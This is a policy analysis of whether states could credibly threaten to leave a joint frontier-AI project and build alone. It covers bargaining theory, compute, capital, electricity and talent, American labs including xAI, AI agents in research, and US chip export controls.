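# Which states could build frontier AI on their own

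## What a solo program needs and when a threat to leave counts

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Only a few companies build them, all based in the United States or China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Other states could take part through a proposed joint project, in which several governments would pool money, computer chips and researchers, build advanced AI together and share the result. Such a project would depend on its members' consent, as pollution treaties do. Barrett (1994) argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that these treaties have to be self-enforcing because no third party can enforce them.

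A member of a joint AI project may threaten to leave and build alone. If the others believe it, the member can ask for more money, more votes or earlier access to the models. Otherwise it has to take roughly what they offer.

A member's outside option is the best it can get after leaving. An exit threat is a member's statement that it will leave. The threat is credible if leaving would serve the member better than staying on the terms offered, and empty otherwise. A solo program is an effort under one state's control to build frontier models and keep pace with the leaders. Training a single good model does not qualify, because the frontier moves on within months.

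### When an outside option changes the bargain

Bargaining theory gives a fairly precise answer for the simplest case, in which two parties divide a fixed gain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) starts from the idea that a party can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's own interest. In its model, the parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the gain by a factor d, slightly below 1. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, so the proposer has to offer just as much as that next turn is worth to the other side. If the proposer keeps a share x, the responder gets 1 − x, and could get dx by refusing. Setting the two equal gives x = 1/(1 + d), which is close to a half when delay shrinks the gain only slightly.

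Now suppose the responder can leave for an alternative worth e. If e is less than the half or so it would get by continuing to bargain, leaving would hurt it, and the proposer knows this and doesn't change the offer. If e is more than half, the proposer has to match it and keeps 1 − e. An alternative worth 0.3 of the gain thus leaves the split at about 50:50, while one worth 0.6 moves it to 60:40 in the responder's favor. Economists call this the outside option principle, which says that an alternative changes the bargain only if it beats what the party would get inside. *Outside Options* (Muthoo 2009) gives the example of an economist who bargains over pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The rival offer sets a minimum wage for the bargain, but has no effect if the wage would have been higher anyway.

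Economists had often instead treated the outside option as the payoff each side gets if talks fail and split the remaining gain evenly, which would give 0.65 to the party with the 0.3 alternative. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both predictions, and the principle performed well against the older method. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) had already modelled two pressures that push bargainers to agree, impatience and the risk that talks break down. How each side fares during a deadlock, such as the income of the firm and the workers during a strike, therefore matters even when neither side intends to leave.

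An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works for an AI project. Staying in is worth $100 billion to the member. A solo program would cost $500 billion, which is also the budget of a proposed joint project of middle powers, and success would bring a prize worth $2 trillion. People dispute whether frontier AI is worth that much and whether a runner-up gets nothing; the example takes the prize as given. The value of leaving is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost:

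| Chance that the solo program succeeds | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Threat to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$300 billion | $100 billion | empty |
| 25% | $0 | $100 billion | empty |
| 30% | $100 billion | $100 billion | break-even |
| 40% | $300 billion | $100 billion | credible |

At 40%, the other members have to offer something worth at least $300 billion or let the member leave. Between 25% and 30%, the solo program covers its expected cost, but the threat to leave still isn't credible because staying is worth more. So a state has to show that building frontier AI alone would be worth more to it than staying, not just that it would be profitable.

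The chance of success also depends on other people's decisions. Suppose the member has a 40% chance if chips keep arriving and none if they stop, and there is a 50% chance that a foreign supplier will cut it off after the member has spent the money. The member's chance of success then drops to 20% and the expected value of leaving falls to minus $100 billion, so a threat to leave that would be credible with a secure chip supply no longer is.

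The theory is less clear-cut than the table. With three or more parties, it no longer predicts a single outcome. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give an example, which they credit to Avner Shaked, in which patient players can end up with any division, depending on what each expects the others to do. Small changes in who may leave, and when, also matter. In another of Shaked's results, when a player can leave right after the other side refuses an offer, saying "this is my last offer" may succeed or fail, even if both sides play rationally. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2026) covers a seller facing a keen buyer, who values the good at h, and a less keen one, who values it at l. The principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is higher. Without further assumptions, any price from h/2 up to h is possible, so even a poor alternative can raise the seller's price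 if everyone expects it to.

These results weaken the claim that an empty threat never earns anything, but a narrower claim still holds, and it is the one that matters for a joint AI project. A member whose outside option is worth less than its share would be worse off leaving, so the others can refuse its demands without losing it. Members who misjudge each other's options may still give in to a bluff, which is a reason to assess those options carefully.

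Economists use a similar idea for groups, called internal stability. An agreement is internally stable when no member gains by leaving alone, taking everyone else's membership as given, which is part of the definition in *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*. *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) traces the concept to 1983 work on cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues. A joint AI project is internally stable exactly when every member's threat to leave alone is empty. The comparison with climate treaties is limited, because a state that quits a treaty still benefits from the other members' emissions cuts, while an AI project can deny a former member access to its models.

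### Four acts that all get called exit

The worked example describes building alone, the most expensive option for a departing member. Governments and commentators often also use the word "exit" for three other acts with quite different costs.

A member can leave and use another supplier's model, for example by subscribing to an American model or running an open-weight one, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with enough chips can use it. This costs a tiny fraction of a solo program, and it may be the best outside option for a state that mainly wants good AI for its hospitals and ministries. But the state then depends on someone else's decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a government can withdraw within days a model served over the internet, and that China could restrict later generations of the open-weight models that its firms now give away.

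A project that could survive the departure of any one state may still break apart if four leave together and pool their resources. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-enforcement* (Chander and Tulkens, 2005) distinguishes internal stability from coalitional stability, which concerns departures by groups. A state with money but no chips cannot credibly threaten to leave alone, though perhaps it could alongside a partner that has chips.

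A member can also withhold an input that the others need, such as a machine, a material or a component, without having to build anything itself. This supply leverage works more by making deadlock painful for the others while the member waits than by improving the member's outside option. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, modelled a related case, in which bargainers can use legal, military or political power to impose a settlement at some harm to themselves. Self-inflicted harm weakens supply leverage too, because a company that stops selling loses its customers, and its government has to care enough about the dispute to accept that loss. Still, a state with no hope of building a frontier model may have considerable power to stop others from building one.

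### The five inputs, at the scale of late 2026

A solo program needs chips, continuing access to more chips, capital, electricity and talent. The leading companies show how much of each.

Analysts measure computing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimate for Google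 DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

Those numbers are already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity each by the end of 2026. With newer chips, that would provide roughly four times the compute of a year earlier, or about 7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI. Amazon's Indiana campus alone held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and the company then called xAI, now part of SpaceX, planned to expand its Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee to around 1.4 million.

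Outsiders can more easily stop a state from getting new chips next year than take away the chips it already has. A program buys chips from a designer, who depends on a factory, and either sale may require an export licence, which a government can refuse. Renting through a cloud company adds another party that can refuse. The market has some slack, as Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That slack may not last, and a state that waits could find fewer chips for sale. Demand from OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped push up the hourly price of AI chips by about 30% in 2026. If the two companies start at 20% of world compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will reach around 80% within five years.

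OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Most of that is rent, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A state that feared depending on a foreign owner would have to buy and build its own, and would need the capital up front. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts 2026 spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies, which rent out such hardware, at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP.

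States have paid for independence in satellite navigation, even from an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States kept the ability to deny the GPS signal in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each responded by paying for a satellite system of their own (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), and together they spent tens of billions of dollars. But one AI company now plans to spend a similar sum on compute in a single year, and that spending grows every year.

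A solo program needs a lot of electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have supplied about 1.5 million average American homes, and 5 or 6 gigawatts would supply around four to five million. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use power. Getting electricity quickly seems to matter more than getting it at a low price. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. Cheap power that arrives in 2030 is therefore of limited use to a state trying to catch up now.

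Talent is the hardest of the five to measure. The largest developers employ thousands of people, which is not many for a sizeable state, but far fewer know how to run training at this scale, and they can resign. A state need not recruit them from abroad. A Stanford analysis reported by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind R1, the model that made the Chinese developer DeepSeek famous, had never left China to study or work. The United States cannot count on attracting such people either. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford's AI Index, note that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. No state can require an export licence for what a researcher knows. But good researchers tend to want chips, so a program without compute will struggle to hire or keep them.

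### How companies make an AI chip

Chip designers such as Nvidia and Google usually don't own a factory. They send their designs to a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints the circuits layer by layer onto silicon discs called wafers. For the finest features, the fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines.

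The finished wafer yields logic chips, which do the arithmetic. These chips need data very quickly, so the manufacturer places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside them. Very few firms make HBM in volume. Joining the logic and memory into one unit is called advanced packaging, and it requires almost as much precision as the fab. The packaged chips then go into servers, which are networked together in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* breaks chip output down into HBM, packaging and logic wafers. A shortage of any one of these limits the number of finished chips.

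Production of advanced AI chips is concentrated in Taiwan. The data vendor WireScreen, in *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025 at about 90%, through the company TSMC, with South Korea at 6%, the United States at 3% and China at 1%. Vendors' figures deserve some caution, but customs data are consistent with the general picture. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's trade research, notes that companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Even the United States, which has the leading designers and the most compute, does not make its own chips from start to finish, so no state would pass a literal test of self-sufficiency. It is more useful to ask who could stop the supply and whether they would dare to.

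### Why the cost of one training run misleads

Most of the cost of a frontier model falls outside its final training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the version for release, though public discussion often counts only that run. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final runs. If that held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of the company's compute, or under $4 billion of a reported $16 billion. A government would also have to budget for the experiments that precede the final run, many of which fail.

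A state that wants a model only for its own agencies could perhaps skip inference and save half the cost, but it would give up the customers who pay for the next round. Private developers rely on that revenue to buy chips. Anthropic's annualized sales, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Without users, the treasury would have to cover the whole cost of a solo program every year.

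Cheaper chips help the leader as much as a state trying to catch up, and the leader spends the savings on going further. This weakens the usual case for optimism, which is that costs are falling. AI chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, and better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. A state that copied OpenAI's 2025 fleet one year late would pay roughly three-quarters of the original price. But if OpenAI quadrupled its compute again in that year, the state would have a quarter as much as the company. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year.

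A fast follower is a developer that accepts being some months behind the leaders in return for lower costs. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is capable but clearly behind the best models. When British and American government testers gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On 41 separate tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in about twenty. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap is in maximum ability, not in what ordinary customers get. A follower's model would be good enough for many purposes, but it is a weaker basis for a threat to leave, at least if the benefits go to whoever is ahead.

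### Where the compute is, and who owns it

How much compute a state has depends on what one counts. The most intuitive measure is where the chips are located. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI traced chips through customs and production records and found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The American share of new compute reportedly rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models.

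Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to America's share by location. The similarity is partly chance, because the ownership figure includes data centres that the five companies run abroad and excludes other American owners such as SpaceX. The figure is also a poor guide to who uses the compute, because Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the developer training on them.

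China's compute is harder to estimate on any measure. The ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk) includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, and puts China's share at about an eighth of the world total. An earlier Epoch AI count of known chip clusters gave China 15%, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds. Lists of the largest sites are also a poor guide to China's share. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reported that China has three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres, but those sixty account for only about 27% of deployed compute.

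| What the analysts counted | United States | China | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by the country where the chips ended up | 72% | about 10% | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Known chip clusters by location | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute that five American companies own | 71% | – | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute within reach of Chinese users, including rented and smuggled chips | – | about 12% | compared with the world total at the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk |

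None of these measures what a government could use. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps states' positions in the AI supply chain and separates the firms based in a country from the production on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions and Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither being home to a firm nor hosting production gives a government control on its own.

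A large data centre that stands in one state but belongs to a company from another is an awkward case. The host government could seize the building, but it could not make the owner's home government license new chips, and a stock of chips that stops growing soon becomes a small share of the world total. World AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a state with 6% of the total and no new deliveries would have 2% a year later.

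### The test for each state

Any state that threatens to build alone has to answer four questions. Which of the five inputs does it control, meaning that its program could keep using them if foreign governments and companies turned hostile? Who could withhold the rest, and what would they lose by doing so? How long would it take to replace what they withheld? Given those answers, would the state be better off leaving than accepting the terms it is offered to stay?

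Whether a threat to leave counts depends heavily on how long the state would need to replace the inputs it lacks. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a leading developer's compute grows only that fast, a state whose own compute stays flat for the three years it needs to replace a missing input ends up about sixteen times further behind than when it left. The threat may therefore fail even if the government could eventually replace that input.

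A state that fails this test can still have some power over the others if it has a better supplier, willing partners or an input they cannot do without. These sources of power need to be counted separately because the other members can respond to them differently. The other members have to improve their offer to a state that can build alone, but if a state can only withhold a component, they can also stockpile it or pay someone else to make it.

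## The United States

The United States already has most of what a solo program needs. Epoch AI thinks that five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), probably have more compute than any other AI developers in the world. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The US lead is narrower by number of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. A model can be notable for its citations or historical importance as well as its performance, so the count is a better measure of how many groups can build a respectable model than of who is ahead. Companies produced about 92% of the world's notable models that year, and universities on their own produced one.

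### Who pays, and for what

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy much of the hardware. Their combined capital spending rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned total for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent over $515 billion, slightly more than the budget of the proposed joint project of middle powers. Not all of it goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery.

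Investors can also provide very large sums to a single company. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June stock market listing, SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion in total.

This spending has begun to strain even the richest companies. The four had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, in the latest twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI*, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion of market value in one day after its results. Slow growth in search advertising was part of the reason. If investors became unwilling to fund this spending, the federal government would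 have to pay for the program itself or accept a slower one. A sudden stop looks unlikely, since Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

The largest AI data centers are American too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, first with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware in operation. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Roughly one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the ranking may be wrong. The five sites with the largest planned capacity are also in the United States, and the biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

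### xAI, a late entrant with money and chips

A state that starts now would be entering late. xAI also entered late, with almost every resource money can buy. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November.

xAI built its data centres very quickly. According to the prospectus, the first cluster of Colossus 1, in Memphis, came online in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus 2 in 91, while a new 100-megawatt data centre normally takes about two years. This comparison somewhat overstates xAI's speed, because Colossus 1 went into an existing factory building and a first cluster is only part of a site. But according to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, then the most in any single data centre, and twice that five months later.

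SpaceX's AI division, which includes the social network X, spent $12.7 billion on capital investments in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The Decoder reports that the division's operating loss roughly quadrupled in 2025, reaching $6.36 billion.

SpaceX says that Grok reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond, a test made of expert-written science questions, within two years of its first release, but this is a single test that the company chose. Matching a leading model on published tests is also easier than it sounds. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis once suggested that xAI's training methods might let it overtake OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but xAI had not done so by December 2026.

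In May 2026 xAI rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower rate for the first two months, according to the prospectus text quoted in Willison (2026). That comes to $15 billion a year, more than the whole AI division invested in 2025.

Musk explained the deal by saying that xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, as quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to* attributes the deal to the site's mixture of chip types, which made it a poor place to train Grok. According to KOCPC, The Information reported on an internal memo that put xAI's use of its chips at about 11% of their theoretical training output. Waiting for memory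 and network traffic lowers this figure even when every chip is busy, so it doesn't mean that 89% of the chips sat idle. It does suggest that xAI bought hardware faster than it learned to use it.

Weak demand for Grok may have played a part, but the evidence conflicts. 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI’s First Memphis Data Center* quotes a TechCrunch article on "plummeting" use of Grok, whereas the prospectus reports that monthly users of Grok's features rose from 89 million in December 2025 to 117 million in March. Anthropic's reason for the deal is clearer. It had planned for tenfold growth but in early 2026 was growing at a rate of eightyfold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), so it badly needed chips.

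xAI hasn't given up. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed the deal, and SpaceX's AI investment reached $16.4 billion in the third quarter, by the figures in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The division's revenue that quarter nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company as AI revenue nearly*, lists computing leases to Anthropic and Google among the sources. Some of the money for the next Grok thus comes from a competitor that had more use for the chips.

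With money and unrestricted access to chips, xAI reached the top five by compute in under three years, but not the lead. It also had help that a foreign government would lack. It could recruit from the same labor market as the other American labs, Nvidia had reserved chips for it, and X gave it an existing audience. A government could tolerate losses for longer, but that wouldn't make its chips run more efficiently. In the worked example, a member needed a 30% chance of success for going alone to be as good as staying in the joint project. One company's experience can't establish the odds, but 30% looks optimistic for a state that starts in 2027 with less than xAI had.

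### AI agents as research staff

Latecomers now face an obstacle that hardly existed when xAI started. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, do part of the work of building the next model by writing code, running experiments and monitoring training. A developer with a better model therefore has better agents, and one with more compute can run more of them. Outsiders are limited to the versions that the companies sell.

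In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). These figures are shares of work, and the gain in speed could be much smaller. If the 26% took no time and people did everything else at their old pace, the company would get through about 35% more work.

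OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A government that bought as much for each of 1,000 researchers, over 250 working days, would pay $600 million a year, about 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A solo program could easily afford the agents, as long as an American company was willing and allowed to sell them.

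In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab credited the unusually good score of one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave an interview in which he called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

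The October report should probably count for more than the interview, because it is based on measurements, while the interview gives the judgment of an executive with a product to promote. Both could still be right if the effect has only just become large enough to notice. If agents do speed up research, each month of delay sets a latecomer back further than the month before, and the American threat to leave grows stronger even if the US government does nothing.

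### Power, neighbors and researchers

Electricity is the most immediate constraint. According to SpaceX's prospectus, American generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, when China's grew about twice as fast. SpaceX hopes to sell computing in orbit, so it has a reason to exaggerate the grid's problems, but the growth rates are easy to check. A developer with chips, money and an empty building may still have to wait for a grid connection. Microsoft has already cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

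Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, which can provoke local opposition. The Decoder took SpaceX's spending on turbines as a sign of more conflicts over data centres. Such opposition can delay a project or force it to move, but it threatens the country's overall capability less, because the five largest planned sites are in five different states and a refusal in one county doesn't bind others. Only similar resistance in many places at once, or a national limit, would change the answer for the United States.

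Immigration by AI researchers has fallen 89% since 2017, and Stanford HAI puts the drop at 80% in the last year alone. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, and the fall in arrivals hasn't caused the researchers who built today's models to leave. The damage would show over five or ten years, unless AI agents take over enough of the work to make up for the missing researchers.

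### The companies own the capability

By a strict reading, the United States has no solo program, because private owners, not the government, control the companies that build the models. Musk has about 82% of the votes in SpaceX, according to the prospectus. Either side can end Anthropic's Colossus agreement with 90 days' notice, and Musk has also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI does things that "harm humanity". Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk later described the arrangement as far shorter than the published term. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. One private owner could therefore withdraw a large block of compute from a leading American developer within months,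 for reasons unrelated to national policy.

Private ownership of models and data centres would limit what the United States could promise in a joint project more than it would limit its ability to leave. If the government left, it wouldn't have to start a program or find $500 billion, because the companies would keep building models with their investors' money, as they do now. While it stayed, it couldn't hand over the companies' models or data centres unless the owners agreed or the law compelled them, and the other members would have good reason to ask whether it was relying on consent or on the law.

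### How long the threat would last without foreign chips

The country's weakest point is its supply of chips, almost all of which come from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's American expansion began operating only in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. SpaceX, Tesla and Intel have announced a chipmaking venture called Terafab, but SpaceX says in its prospectus that specific projects still have no agreed timetable or budget. Neither TSMC's expansion nor Terafab would replace Taiwanese production soon.

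If deliveries stopped, the existing chips would keep working. Google expects its servers to last about six years. American companies could also shift chips from other uses to frontier AI. About 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 72%, had gone to the United States, and the five leading developers were using about 6 million. Giving those five all 14 million would a little more than double their compute, which equals six or seven months of growth at OpenAI's recent pace of fourfold a year. The companies would have to turn away cloud customers and take chips from their advertising systems, and the spare capacity shrinks as the frontier developers take a larger share.

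What happens after that depends on where the new chips go. If a war or an earthquake stopped production for almost every country, the United States would still have the largest stock in the world, and its threat to leave could stay credible for years. The main country still getting new chips would be China, which makes some of its own.

If the suppliers sent everything to a rival project instead, the lead would disappear much faster. If the world's stock of AI compute is 100 units, 72 are in the United States and 28 are elsewhere. The rest of the world would match the United States once the total reached 144, which would take about four months at the 2025 growth rate, when the stock tripled. This is a theoretical worst case. Most of the chips are American designs, mainly from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so the factories couldn't simply keep making them for someone else without the designers'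 consent. The new owners would also need sites with enough power to run the chips, and a 100-megawatt site normally takes about two years to build.

A reasonable guess is that the American threat would remain credible for one to two years after such a cut-off, then weaken quickly. If the American stock of compute stayed flat while leading developers elsewhere increased theirs 2.5-fold a year, their compute would grow about sixfold in two years. The suppliers would also lose their biggest customers if they carried out the cut-off.

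As long as the United States keeps getting chips, it can credibly threaten to leave a joint project, because leaving would mostly mean carrying on as before. The project would have to offer the United States something it can't get alone, most obviously a guaranteed supply of chips and limits on what its rivals build.

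## US controls on chips and chipmaking tools

American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese factories that make them use American tools, so US export law applies to the chips wherever the buyer is. A government that wants to build frontier AI alone therefore either needs US permission to buy them or depends on the US not starting to require it.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

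The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch restrict exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed regulations and decides on licences without a vote in Congress. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which binds exporters at once and invites comments afterwards. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the agency relied on the 2018 act to skip prior notice and comment for its latest chip rule.

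Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and sometimes the use. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main control covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold just below the score of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. It also covers some lower-scoring chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The threshold stays the same as chips improve, and the researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, that even a high-end Apple processor might cross it one day.

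BIS groups destination countries in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group D:1 covers states that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. A state can be in several groups. D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. The regulations also specify whether officials review a licence application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case.

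The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad. Without it, they would be easy to avoid, because almost no AI chips are shipped from the United States. A good made abroad falls under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is. Every leading-edge fab depends on American tools, so TSMC may need a US licence to ship a chip from Taiwan even if neither the designer nor the buyer is American. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule for advanced chips applies to every destination. An exporter to France doesn't need a licence today, but the chips are already under US jurisdiction, so BIS could restrict them just by changing the list of sales that need a licence.

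### From China to the Gulf, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for China were introduced by BIS (2022). They also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. At the time, the performance test for whether a chip was controlled included the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia soon began to sell Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links and nearly the same computing power.

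A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and extended the licence requirement to the rest of groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with a few exceptions. The Gulf states, Vietnam and much of Central Asia now needed American permission for AI chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law summary, says the rule took effect on November 17, 2023 and was meant to close loopholes in the controls on China. The Gulf states, which had money, energy and an interest in AI, lost free access to chips mainly because of what China might do with the chips.

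The 2023 rule also made licence requirements depend on where a buyer is headquartered, so a subsidiary in Europe or Southeast Asia needs a licence if its ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies later became unsure whether this still applied, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls further back in the supply chain, to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The rule added eight entries to the control list, revised eight others, and brought more foreign-made goods under US law, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

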